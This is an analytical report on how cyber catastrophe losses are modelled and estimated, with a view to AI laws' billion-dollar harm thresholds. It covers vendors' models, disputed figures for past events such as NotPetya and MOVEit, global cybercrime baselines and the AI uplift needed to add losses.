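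chance of at least one event above x in a year = 1 − e^(−F(x))

When F(x) is small, the chance of a loss above x in a given year is almost the same as F(x). All three events exceed $1 billion, so the chance of losing more than that is about 2.6% a year. The chance is 0.6% for $10 billion and 0.1% for $50 billion. The 1-in-200-year loss is $12 billion, because the chance of losing more than $2 billion is 0.6%, just over the 0.5% limit, and the chance of losing more than $12 billion is about 0.1%.

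Estimating the chance of passing a billion-dollar threshold requires the first of those probabilities, the 2.6%. The average annual loss cannot replace it, because very different risks can have the same average. A $1.6 billion event with a frequency of 10% and a $160 billion event with a frequency of 0.1% both have the same average of $0.16 billion, but the first passes the threshold about a hundred times as often. The 1-in-200-year loss is more informative but still incomplete. A 1-in-200-year loss of $12 billion shows only that the chance of passing $1 billion is at least 0.5%, when it is actually 2.6%.

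Most of the chance of passing the billion-dollar threshold comes from the smallest and most frequent event in the catalogue. The operating-system worm, the kind of event that worries insurers most, contributes only about 4% of that chance, though it accounts for more than a third of the average annual loss. The legal question could be easier to answer than an insurer's question about its worst year, because smaller events leave more of a record.

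The estimated chance of passing the threshold can still change abruptly if a common event's loss is close to it. If the law is interpreted to exclude lost income, and lost income makes up 51% of each loss, the share Munich Re reports for cyber claims, the accounting worm's loss falls to $0.98 billion, just below the threshold. The yearly chance of passing the threshold then falls from 2.6% to 0.6%, a drop of about three quarters caused only by the change in legal interpretation.

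The 2.6% is also only a yearly figure. Over five years of use it becomes about 12%.

To use the result, a developer would have to remove accidental outages and then add its own AI model's estimated uplift to the baseline that remains. Users of Moody's cyber model can already remove events from the catalogue by tag.

### Where the inputs come from

According to CyberCube, cyber models use data on each firm's industry, revenue, security practices, and suppliers, along with outside scans of its network, intelligence about attackers, and past losses. Each kind of data helps with different steps.

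Insurance claims are most useful for estimating the damage to each firm. Georgiou's response costs come from real claims, smoothed to protect clients' confidentiality. Claims are much weaker evidence about how often catastrophes happen, because nearly all of them come from incidents that each affected only one firm. They also go out of date. CyberCube's director of actuarial modelling, Doug Fullam, told Tech Monitor that data a decade or more old is often considered irrelevant.

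Scans help modellers estimate the footprint. A scanning company can see from outside which remote-access services a firm has left open to the internet and which known flaws it has not repaired. To see inside the network, it needs the firm's consent and a device or program installed there. Pain warns that modellers sometimes match scan results to the wrong company, so more detailed data do not always make a model more reliable.

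Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as their skills, motives and usual methods. It helps modellers decide which events belong in the catalogue and which attackers could carry them out. Some of it comes from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to attract hackers and observe them.

Experts estimate the remaining inputs, including the frequencies of events that have never happened and the largest share of the world's computers that a worm could reach. Pain reports that specialist modelling firms mainly use scenarios written by experts.

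CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports a 2025 survey of 93 cybersecurity specialists on points where the two companies had little or no data. Most respondents thought that a severe malware event could infect a quarter of all systems worldwide, with only 15% fully compromised. None of the scenarios they considered realistic fully compromised more than half. They would not be surprised by another event on the scale of NotPetya or WannaCry, a ransomware worm that also spread around the world in 2017.

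A modeller can use these answers directly as inputs. The 15% limits the footprint of the worst worm in the catalogue, but the companies' summary does not make clear whether it means 15% of all systems or 15% of infected ones. If it means infected systems, the worst case would be a quarter as large. Reading it as all systems fits better with the 50% limit, which refers to the world's systems.

The respondents also judged that good defences, such as prompt patching, segmented networks and backups, cut a firm's chance of being affected by 50% to 80%, and cut the cost by a similar amount. Because the two effects multiply, a well-defended firm's expected loss is 25% of an undefended firm's if both reductions are 50%, and 4% if both are 80%, a roughly sixfold difference.

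The specialists expected a broad cloud outage to last hours to days and thought one longer than 72 hours unlikely. They estimated that a one-day outage at a firm's most important provider would cost the firm about 1% of its yearly revenue. A firm takes in only about 0.27% of its yearly revenue on an average day, so the estimate either includes large costs beyond that day's lost sales or is too high. The survey alone is not enough to tell which.

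The opinions of 93 specialists are better than one modeller's guess, and the spread of their answers is also useful. But the specialists have all seen the same few large incidents, so their agreement may reflect shared memories of the 2017 attacks more than independent knowledge of what is possible. They also answered before models such as Claude Mythos Preview were finding software flaws on their own.

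### Where the comparison with hurricanes fails

Hurricane modellers go through the same five steps.

| Step | Hurricane model | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Simulated storms, based on the frequency, location and strength of past ones | Attacks and outages, mostly written by experts |
| Footprint | Buildings in the path of the wind | Firms that use the product or provider and have not protected themselves |
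| Damage | Repair cost as a share of rebuilding cost, which rises with wind speed | Days offline, lost income, and the costs of recovery and lawsuits |
| Policy terms | Deductibles and limits | The same, plus waiting periods and new exclusions |
| Simulation | 10,000 years or more | The same |

The last two rows carry over well, since the arithmetic does not depend on the cause of the loss. The first three do not, and the most basic reason is that attackers choose their targets. Andrew Kwon, an actuary at the insurer Zurich, said in Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's study that "a hurricane does not evolve to bypass defenses". Hurricane modellers can estimate storms and the strength of buildings separately, because stronger roofs do not change a storm's path. In cyber, attacks and defences affect each other. If banks improve their defences, criminals may turn to the banks' suppliers, so a change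 in the third step can alter the frequencies in the first.

The second difference is that software changes within months, while buildings last for decades and a record of past storms remains useful for a long time. Windows 7 was the point of failure in several of the worst simulated years in Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's study of September 2019, and Microsoft stopped supporting it the following January. CyberCube calls its scenarios "a moving target" that needs frequent revision. Hurricane models change too, but mainly because modelers add more evidence of the same kind. Moody's, for example, added more than $6 billion of detailed loss data to a recent version after only two years.

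Third, nothing in cyber corresponds to wind speed. Engineers can measure the wind at many buildings and draw a curve relating it to repair bills. Latchman notes that similar buildings suffer different damage in the same wind, and modellers allow for that with a range around the curve. Malware has no scale of strength, so modellers can't draw a similar curve for it. The same file-wiping program can stop one firm's work for an afternoon and another's for a month, depending on whether their backups survive. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk restored its systems from a subsidiary that happened to be offline when the malware struck. Physical conditions such as sea temperature also limit how strong a storm can become, whereas modellers take the limit on a worm's reach from surveys like the one above.

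These differences make cyber models hard to check. Florida has a commission that sets standards for hurricane models, and insurers can compare a model's results with the claims from each new storm. Pain notes that no cyber event has yet caused extreme losses on cyber policies, so cyber models can't be tested this way, and the vendors' results differ widely. *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role* (Johansmeyer, 2024) describes property catastrophe models as the common language in which insurers and investors trade risk, and reports that the market does not yet trust cyber models in the same way. The data company Verisk has since put several independent cyber models on the platform it uses for natural disasters (*Integrate cyber with your total view of risk*, 2026). This makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't provide loss data from a cyber catastrophe to test them on.

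Simulating more years does not make the 0.1% annual frequency any less doubtful either. In a run of 10,000 years, the hypothetical $60 billion event would appear about ten times, and chance alone could easily make it seven or thirteen. A run of 100,000 years, the length Moody's uses for American wildfires, would only reduce that random variation relative to the count.

Coalition is more hopeful and calls cyber "the most knowable peril", because an insurer can keep scanning its clients' systems and update its figures as they change. This helps with the second step, since scans can show which firms run the accounting program and which have repaired it. They can't show how often someone will write a worm for it.

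## What past cyber disasters cost, and why the figures are disputed

No cyber event has been as large as the worst ones that modellers simulate, so the only evidence about real losses comes from smaller worms, break-ins and outages. Even those have no agreed cost, because no official body adds up the losses and most published totals come with no explanation of how they were calculated.

### Twenty-four events and 93 estimates

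*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to collect estimates of what past cyber disasters cost. It contains 93 estimates from 20 public sources, covering 24 events from 1998 to 2024. Johansmeyer is a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher who used to run the unit at Verisk that estimates the cost of disasters for insurers.

The dataset includes only events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit a significant number of victims. Setting the minimum below $1 billion added two events, the Sasser worm and the CryptoLocker ransomware. The victim requirement excludes large attacks on one company, such as the 2017 data theft from the credit bureau Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion. The state AI laws have no such requirement, so a billion-dollar threshold could cover some events that the dataset omits.

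Many of the estimates in Johansmeyer's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) come from popular articles with titles like "the ten worst computer viruses". Ten of its 24 events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that may all copy the same original. Johansmeyer used a single estimate if he had only one, and roughly the average if he had several close together, unless one source was much more credible. When the estimates were far apart, he picked one based on his judgment of the sources. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion, which he called "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

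The table shows ten of the events, in billions of dollars.

| Event | Year | Published estimates | Chosen value | Chosen value in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 7.7–15 | 15 | 32.3 |
| Klez | 2001 | 9–19.8 | 18.9 | 39.6 |
| Nimda | 2001 | 0.6–1.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| SoBig | 2003 | 30–37.1 | 37 | 73 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 4–38.5 | 38 | 72.8 |
| WannaCry | 2017 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 3–57 | 10 | 13 |
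| MOVEit | 2023 | 1–15.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Change Healthcare | 2024 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | 1–5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The article's totals do not match. The 24 rows of the final table add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, but another table, which groups the events by how closely their estimates match, comes to about $378 billion. The total for each of the three large groups in that table is about 6% higher than the sum of the group's events. Two years of inflation at 3%, the rate Johansmeyer used in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, would produce that gap, so he probably adjusted the two tables to different years. The $356 billion figure is better because the percentages in his text match it.

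Smaller inconsistencies also affect the total, by about 1% at most. The chosen value for the Melissa virus is $1.3 billion in two tables and $2.3 billion in a third, and the value for Nimda is $1.5 billion in one place and $1.1 billion in another.

### Half the total follows one firm

Three email worms, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, account for $185 billion, or 52% of the total. The value chosen for each follows an estimate by mi2g, a British security consultancy that was often in the news in the early 2000s.

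Published estimates for SoBig fall into two clusters, around $30 billion and around $37 billion. Johansmeyer chose the higher cluster because it included mi2g's estimate. He did the same for Klez, where the clusters were about $9 billion and $19 billion. For MyDoom, five sources gave $38 billion and mi2g gave $38.5 billion, so the five may be repeating mi2g's number. Only the website Techopedia differed, giving a range of $4 billion to $22 billion. If he had used the lowest published figure for each of the three worms, the dataset's total would have been about $100 billion lower.

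mi2g did not publish its methods openly. When the journalist behind the Loose Wire Blog tried to check the MyDoom figure, the full report was on sale for £29.38. Other people in the field were scathing. Vmyths' *Absurd MyDoom damage values* (2004), from a website that debunked virus scares, pointed out that $38.5 billion was 40% of the damage to New York City on 11 September 2001. Even rival antivirus firms, which had something to gain from alarming numbers, accused mi2g of exaggerating, according to Techdirt's *More Virus Industry Overhype On Damage Numbers* (2004). mi2g defended its estimate in a letter that appeared in The Register's *Counting the cost of cybergeddon*.

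Johansmeyer knows about this criticism and calls it perhaps the greatest indicator of mi2g's credibility. That is hard to accept, because the criticism shows that people noticed mi2g but is no evidence that the firm had measured anything. He also argues that the context of the estimates suggests some method lay behind them. That may be true, but nobody can check the method without seeing it.

Critics also attacked the other main source of early figures, the research firm Computer Economics. Leyden (2002), in *Lies, damned lies and anti-virus statistics*, reported that the antivirus industry dismissed the firm's $13.2 billion total for malware damage in 2001 as a "guesstimate". That total included $635 million for Nimda. Johansmeyer's dataset includes the same $635 million figure but credits it to a 2012 Yahoo Finance article. He saw no way to choose between that article and Techopedia, so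 he used Techopedia's higher figure. As articles repeat figures like these, readers lose track of the original source, and counting each article as a source then makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### NotPetya

NotPetya's losses should be the easiest to estimate, since the attack is recent and many of its victims were large companies that had to report their losses. Russia's military intelligence service released it in June 2017. It looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. It entered Ukraine through an accounting program called MeDoc and spread to more than 60 countries, as Johansmeyer recounts in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*.

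The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion. When the White House blamed Russia for the attack in February 2018, it mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage", according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware*. The $10 billion figure appeared that August in Wired, which attributed it to a White House assessment and said that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, had confirmed it. Xanni (2018) quotes the passage, which doesn't show how the figure was calculated.

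The dataset's three estimates all lie between $8 billion and $10 billion, but the other two probably don't provide independent support for the $10 billion figure. The $8 billion is a guess by Johansmeyer, who compiled the dataset, made off the cuff at an insurance workshop. The average he reports, $9.3 billion, is consistent with the remaining two both being $10 billion, and one of these probably repeats the other.

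Another way to check the total is to add up the losses of known victims. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* lists six companies, including Maersk and the drug maker Merck, whose reported losses come to about $2.3 billion. In a March 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer reached $4.9 billion:

- about $1.7 billion at Merck, based on insurance data
- $1 billion at the delivery company FedEx
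- $1.3 billion at Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others
- $300 million at Maersk
- up to $560 million in Ukraine

Even these figures are uncertain. Merck's loss is $870 million in the earlier list, about half the later amount. FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million. The Ukrainian figure comes from the country's finance minister, whose "boldest assumption" was 0.5% of national income.

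About half of the $10 billion is therefore untraced. Johansmeyer assumes companies that reported nothing lost very little, because large public companies would have had to disclose a serious loss. If he is right, the true total is closer to $5 billion, but he keeps the $10 billion figure in his dataset.

The total may also be larger, because small private firms do not publish their losses and the traced amount leaves out most of the harm to the victims' customers, which would not appear in the victims' accounts. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, compared those customers with similar firms that had no link to a victim. After the attack, the customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other firms. The victims' suppliers showed no such effect.

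Welburn and Strong (2021), in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, tried to include such losses by modeling how one firm's disruption spreads through the economy. Their range for NotPetya is $3 billion to $57 billion, probably so wide because nobody observes most knock-on losses directly. Those losses depend on how quickly customers find another supplier and how many of their lost sales they make up later, and small changes in those assumptions multiply across thousands of firms. The bottom of the range looks too low, since it is below the $4.9 billion already traced. The top would be right only if untraced losses were more than ten times the traced ones. Johansmeyer discards both ends as outliers, which is reasonable for picking one number but hides a disagreement about how far through the economy to count losses.

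Readers can also mistake a share of infected computers for a share of financial losses. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If that meant money, a Ukrainian loss of $560 million would put the worldwide total at $700 million, less than Merck alone lost. ESET's percentage makes more sense as a share of infections.

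Insurance claims leave records, but there is no standard ratio for converting insured losses into economic ones. In July 2019, Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* put the insured loss from NotPetya above $3 billion, about 30% of the usual estimate of the economic loss. Two claims made up more than 80% of the insured loss, and without them insurers would have paid roughly $600 million. For WannaCry, which had spread a month before NotPetya, the same unit at Verisk put the insured loss at only $50–60 million, about 1.5% of the usual $4 billion estimate of the economic loss.

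The $4 billion figure for WannaCry was a forecast by the modelling firm Cyence. CBS News reported it on 16 May 2017, four days after the outbreak began, as an amount that losses "could reach", but later articles repeated it as the actual loss. Two months after the CBS report, Reuters (2017) put the cost at $8 billion, which is not in Johansmeyer's range.

### CrowdStrike and MOVEit

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that models outages, estimated the loss at $5.4 billion in a report on the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Cyence estimated $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion, and the reasoning it showed was mostly about airlines.

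Johansmeyer chose the $1.7 billion, mainly because of what insurers expected to pay. Four firms estimated the insured loss at between $300 million and $1.5 billion, and insurers had told him that the economic loss was not far above the insured one. But the result depends heavily on the ratio of economic to insured losses. Suppose insurers paid $500 million. If that covered 10% of losses, a share Johansmeyer considers, the economic loss would be $5 billion, close to Parametrix's figure. With NotPetya's ratio it would be about $1.7 billion, the same as Cyence's figure, and with WannaCry's it would be more than $30 billion. Johansmeyer also objects that Parametrix's figure would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, but that comparison is weak evidence because WannaCry's own figure began as a forecast made four days after the attack started.

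MOVEit is a program that companies use to transfer files. In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in it to steal data from many organisations at once. The high estimates of the total loss, $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion, come from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165, an average cost per record published by IBM. Johansmeyer tested this method on two victims that each lost 1.2 million records. It implies a loss of $198 million for each, but neither company announced such a loss. That amount would be nearly 80% of a year's life and health premiums for one victim, the reinsurer Wilton Re, and more than twice what the NotPetya attack cost the other, the software company Nuance.

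That is a good argument against the high figures. He replaced them with an estimate of $1 billion for MOVEit, based on informal interviews with insurers and reinsurers who put the insured loss at around $700 million. But everyone he asked thought the economic loss was below $1 billion, so his own evidence suggests that MOVEit falls just short of a billion-dollar threshold.

Insurers see what a breach costs the companies that hold the data, but some of the harm falls on the people the data describes. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that consumers typically suffer from a breach later, through fraud. A criminal might use a record stolen in the 2023 MOVEit breach to empty someone's bank account in 2026, and nobody would add that loss to the cost of MOVEit.

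The $1.6 billion figure for Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, is also narrow. It is the top of a range that its parent company, UnitedHealth, gave for its own costs from a 2024 attack. It leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that could not get paid, so the total economic loss was probably higher.

### What cybercrime costs in a year

The 24 catastrophes cost an average of about $13 billion a year, a small part of what cybercrime costs. Estimates of cybercrime's yearly total vary widely, partly because they count different things. For example, *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta) cites $16 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 and $442 billion in scam losses worldwide over roughly the same period.

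To set a baseline for judging how much damage AI might add, Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of global cyber losses for the research organisation GovAI. The estimates ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Only seven were global figures from the original sources, and the team inferred the other 20 from surveys, crime reports, cryptocurrency payments and similar data. It gave little weight to the largest, $22.5 trillion from a 2018 RAND model, because RAND had estimated potential rather than actual losses.

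The team's own estimate has three parts. The first covers businesses and uses a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the survey, 43% of firms had a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those suffered a harmful outcome, and the worst incident cost those firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three gives about £570, or $726, per firm. The team then scaled this up to the world:

$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

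The study multiplies by 3 to allow for incidents other than the worst one, by 1.43 million for the number of British businesses with employees, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 for the ratio of the world's economy to Britain's. It rounds the result to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a judgement. It would be 1 if the worst incident were a firm's only cost, and 20 if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average affected firm were as bad as the worst. Those extremes would put business losses anywhere from about $60 billion to $1.2 trillion. The sample also has cost data from fewer than 80 large firms, the group that matters most, so one giant employer could change the average.

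The second part covers individuals and comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, whose average loss to six kinds of cybercrime was $49 a year. The team adjusted this for inflation, divided by the share of cybercrime that the six kinds represent, and scaled up to the world:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The calculation uses a share of 30%, but the same table lists 14%, the study's figure for 2024. Using 14% would more than double the result, to about $444 billion.

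The third part is defence spending. Market research firms put yearly spending on cybersecurity at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The team took $200 billion as a midpoint and counted half, assuming the other half was spent responding to incidents and was already in the business figure.

The parts total about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using the 14% share would raise the total to nearly $750 billion, still inside the interval. The estimate leaves out lost sales and includes a great deal of online fraud that involves no hacking, so it is a poor guide to the kind of loss that SB 53's cyber provision covers.

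Two decades earlier, mi2g had reached the same sum. It estimated the worldwide damage from digital risks in 2004 at $456,134,500,000 to $557,497,700,000, and Vmyths mocked the precision of those figures in *mi2g issues absurdly precise guesstimates* (2005). Either the cost has barely grown while most of the world's commerce moved online, or the two totals measure different things, or at least one is badly wrong.

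### How small an increase would add a billion dollars

With a baseline, the uplift needed to add a given amount of damage is a simple division:

uplift needed = added damage ÷ baseline

The middle column below is Lukosiute and colleagues' central case, and the outer columns apply the same sum to the ends of their interval.

| Added damage in a year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
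|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

An AI system that made criminals slightly more efficient could add a billion dollars of damage without enabling any new kind of attack. The study argues that such efficiency gains could plausibly increase damage by as much as 20%, enough to reach the $100 billion that some companies have treated as catastrophic.

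A useful AI model could add a billion dollars in losses without crossing the state laws' threshold, because those laws require a single incident and the losses could be spread over a million frauds. The 0.2% matters much more under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which adds up losses over 12 months, though victims would still have to show that an AI model caused the losses and that the losses were damage to property.

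Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data on cyber losses are too incomplete to directly detect a rise caused by AI, even after it has happened. A rise of $1 billion is tiny compared with an uncertainty interval $900 billion wide, and even $100 billion would be hard to distinguish from a change in reporting. Repeating the same survey every year would help, because an error that stays constant cancels out when one year is compared with the next. But the average would still jump whenever the sample included a very large victim, and a rise could have causes other than AI.

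The team suggests watching for more specific signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud operations. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether the increase was large enough to matter for policy. Measurement is impossible, so their informed opinion is probably the best anyone can do for now.

### Whether the modest record is reassuring

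Johansmeyer concludes from his dataset that cyber catastrophes have been modest and have become less severe. All 24 together cost slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. About 82% of the losses came before 2005, and no event since 2009 has reached the dataset's average of $14.8 billion. He thinks 2017, when WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $18 billion, looks like the extreme case for future years. In an earlier version of the dataset, he wrote that anyone waiting for "the big one" had probably already missed it.

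He also responds to doubts about his sources by arguing that security firms and journalists tend to exaggerate, so the true losses were probably even smaller. Such exaggeration supports the claim that past losses were modest, but it weakens the claim that they have fallen, because the early figures are the most likely to be exaggerated.

His choices between conflicting estimates all make the decline in losses look larger. He chose a value at or near the top of the range for all five early events whose estimates diverged widely, and at or near the bottom for the two recent ones, MOVEit and CrowdStrike. With his choices, losses averaged $42 billion a year in 1998–2004 and $1.5 billion a year in 2009–2024, a ratio of about 27. Using the lowest estimates for the five early events and the highest for the two recent ones gives $25 billion and $2.7 billion, a ratio of about 9. Losses still decline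 with those estimates, but the ratio is about two thirds smaller.

A more basic objection is that a short record without a disaster may owe a lot to luck. A researcher halted WannaCry on its first day by registering a web address he found in its code, and Maersk recovered from NotPetya because one office happened to be offline. CyberCube recommends asking how past events could have gone worse, since most people find it hard to imagine an insured loss of $30 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries considers it nearly impossible to estimate extreme losses from past events alone, because the data are sparse and victims sometimes hide them. In remarks published by Columbia SIPA (2020), Jonathan Welburn, who helped estimate the NotPetya range, cited the economist Thomas Schelling's warning not to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable.

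Simple arithmetic shows how little a clean record can rule out. If an event has a probability p each year, and years are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

No event in the dataset passed $100 billion in 27 years. If the true chance of one were 2% a year, a run like that would happen 58% of the time, and at 5% a year it would still happen 25% of the time. The yearly chance would have to be above about 10% for such a run to happen less than 5% of the time. If cyber risk changed after 2008, as Johansmeyer believes, only the 16 years from 2009 to 2024 are a fair guide, and that 10% threshold rises to 17%. Those years also came before AI models could find software flaws on their own at scale. Analysts can fit a curve to the losses to estimate the chance of an event larger than any in the record, but the result depends heavily on which curve they pick.

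The record is more useful for a threshold of $1 billion, because events of that size are less rare. By Johansmeyer's figures, four since 2009 clearly passed it: WannaCry, NotPetya, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike was an accident, which leaves three attacks in 16 years, or about one every five years. The dataset also lists MOVEit and a 2024 attack on CDK, a software supplier to car dealers, at $1 billion each, and including them raises the rate to about one every three years. Counting attacks on single companies, such as Equifax, would raise it further.

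Even before AI, the chance of a billion-dollar attack in a given year was probably around 17% to 27%, if the law counts all economic loss. The chance is lower if the law counts only damaged or lost property, but how much lower is unclear because these estimates do not separate destroyed data and machines from lost income.

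## How uncertain the estimates of the largest losses are

Between three and five past cyberattacks have caused losses of at least $1 billion. None has caused a loss of $100 billion, so any estimate for losses that large comes from a simulation, a curve fitted to smaller losses or someone's opinion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and insurers also need estimates for losses of this size to decide how much money to hold.

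### Chance, parameters and the model itself

The invented catalogue of three events, in which a worm in an accounting program had a yearly frequency of 2%, can mislead in three ways.

Even if every number in the catalogue is right, outcomes still vary by chance. If the worm's true frequency is 2% a year, about 82% of decades pass without it and about 2% have it more than once.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into the model. The 2% frequency came from multiplying three guesses. If each guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the frequency could be anywhere from 0.25% to 16%. The yearly chance of losing more than $1 billion, estimated at 2.6%, could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 15%. The American Academy of Actuaries found that estimates for extreme cyber scenarios can vary tenfold depending on the assumptions.

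Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right structure. For example, the catalogue may lack a whole type of event. After the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) noted that the vendors had little ability to model accidental failures of that kind. This gap would hardly distort an estimate for SB 53, because the state AI laws would not count such an accident. But they would count an attack that no modeller has thought of, which would also be missing from the catalogue.

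Simulating more years reduces only chance variation. Running the model with several sets of inputs can show parameter uncertainty, although vendors' headline figures usually come from a single set. Model uncertainty is the hardest to quantify, and the usual approach is to compare models built by different people.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't. His example of risk was a champagne maker who loses some bottles because they burst. The share that bursts is nearly constant, so the maker can treat it as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty covers situations so unusual that there aren't enough similar cases to work out a frequency.

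Insurers can estimate the frequency of everyday ransomware claims fairly well because they see a great many each year. For billion-dollar attacks, they have only a handful of cases, which may or may not resemble the next one. For a worm that disables a quarter of the world's computers, there is almost no data. A modeller can still assign that worm a probability of 0.1%, and the simulation will treat that figure exactly like a measured frequency.

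### Comparing the three main vendors' models

Guy Carpenter has several times run the same insurance policies through the models of CyberCube, Moody's and Guidewire's Cyence, so differences in the results come from the models and their settings.

In 2023 the broker used an invented portfolio to represent the world's cyber policies. Insurance Insider ILS's *Cyber models view of risk not necessarily converging* reports that estimates of the whole industry's insured loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion at 1 in 200 years, and from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion at 1 in 50. The highest estimate was about twice the lowest at 1 in 200 years and more than four times the lowest at 1 in 50.

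To find out what caused the differences, Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens*, also from 2023, calculated the average annual loss of each of 50,000 sampled policyholders in all three models. The team measured the spread of the three results as their standard deviation divided by their mean, then trained a machine-learning model to predict that spread from the policyholder's characteristics. This let the team separate, for example, the effect of being in retail from the effect of being small.

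The policyholder's revenue had the most influence on the spread between vendors' estimates. Industry had a little over half as much influence, and whether the policy covered regulatory fines had about a third as much. The spread was widest for firms with less than $5 million in sales, since modellers have little data about them and each vendor fills the gaps differently. It was also wide for shops and restaurants, largely because CyberCube expected heavy losses from financial fraud through payment processors.

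Some of the differences reflected how the models categorized firms and losses more than disagreement about hackers. CyberCube sorted firms into 21 industries, Cyence into 18 and Moody's into 34. CyberCube's model also had no separate category for ransom payments at the time and included them in the cost of investigating an incident.

The 2023 study covered only average losses. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) ran the same 50,000 policyholders through newer versions of the vendors' models and added the average loss in years beyond the 1-in-100 and 1-in-200 levels. In those extreme years, revenue mattered even more than it did for average losses, and industry and country mattered less because the worst events hit firms of every kind. Since the previous year, Guidewire had removed some of the most severe events from Cyence's catalogue to keep the extremes plausible, which lowered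 its curve considerably, while CyberCube had raised its own curve after deciding that its largest events would reach more companies.

*Behind the Firewall* repeated the industry-wide comparison for 2024, when insurers collected about $16.6 billion in cyber premiums worldwide. The broker tried to make the comparison fair by checking which exclusions real policies contain and making all three models calculate lost income the same way. The table shows insured losses in billions of dollars.

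| | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1 in 50 years | 24.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| World, 1 in 200 years | 45.6 | 24.1 | 20.1 |
| Europe, 1 in 200 years | 7.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Asia-Pacific, 1 in 200 years | 8.9 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

The highest estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss is 2.3 times the lowest, a slightly larger ratio than in 2023. For a 1-in-50-year loss the ratio is 3.7, slightly smaller than in 2023. The vendors' estimates don't differ from one another by a fixed amount. Cyence's estimate is higher than Moody's for Europe but less than half of Moody's for Asia-Pacific, so an adjustment that brought the two closer in one region would move them further apart in the other.

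A legal threshold specifies the size of a loss, so an estimator has to use the table in reverse, starting from the loss and finding its probability. An insured loss of about $24 billion has a 2% chance a year in CyberCube's model, 0.5% in Cyence's and less than that in Moody's. The probability a regulator receives could therefore differ by a factor of four or more depending on which vendor the developer had hired.

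The make-up of the losses also varies between vendors. In a 1-in-200-year loss, the victims' own lost income is 13% to 46% of the total, and income they lose because a supplier is down is another 17% to 35%. If a court excluded lost income from "damage to property", the remaining figure would be less certain than the total, because the vendors disagree about both the size of the loss and the share to subtract.

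More recent industry curves each use a single vendor's model, so they don't show how much estimates vary between vendors. Guy Carpenter (2025) used only Cyence's model for its latest American curve. Howden Re, another reinsurance broker, used only version 6 of CyberCube's model for *Cygenesis* (2026). On that curve, once every 10 to 18 years cyber insurers should expect a year as bad as property insurers had in 2005, with Hurricane Katrina, or in 2017, with Harvey, Irma and Maria. Losses in such a year would be roughly 40% of premiums, or about $6.6 billion on the 2024 premium, which is close to Moody's figure for a 1-in-50-year loss.

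Cyber insurers have not had a year like that, but this is weak evidence against CyberCube's estimates. If such years occurred once every 10 years on average, a decade without one would happen about 35% of the time, and if they occurred once every 18 years, it would happen more than half the time.

### Why agreement would not show that the models are right

If the three vendors' estimates converged next year, whether an estimator could trust them would depend on why they had converged.

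Guy Carpenter found the models relatively well aligned on data theft, for which there are many past cases, and furthest apart on cloud outages. CyberCube's worst cloud losses were about as large as its worst malware losses, and Moody's were much lower. Agreement on data theft is some evidence that the estimates are right, because claims could have shown a vendor to be wrong. There are no claims from a cloud catastrophe to check the models against, so agreement there would show only that the three teams had made similar assumptions.

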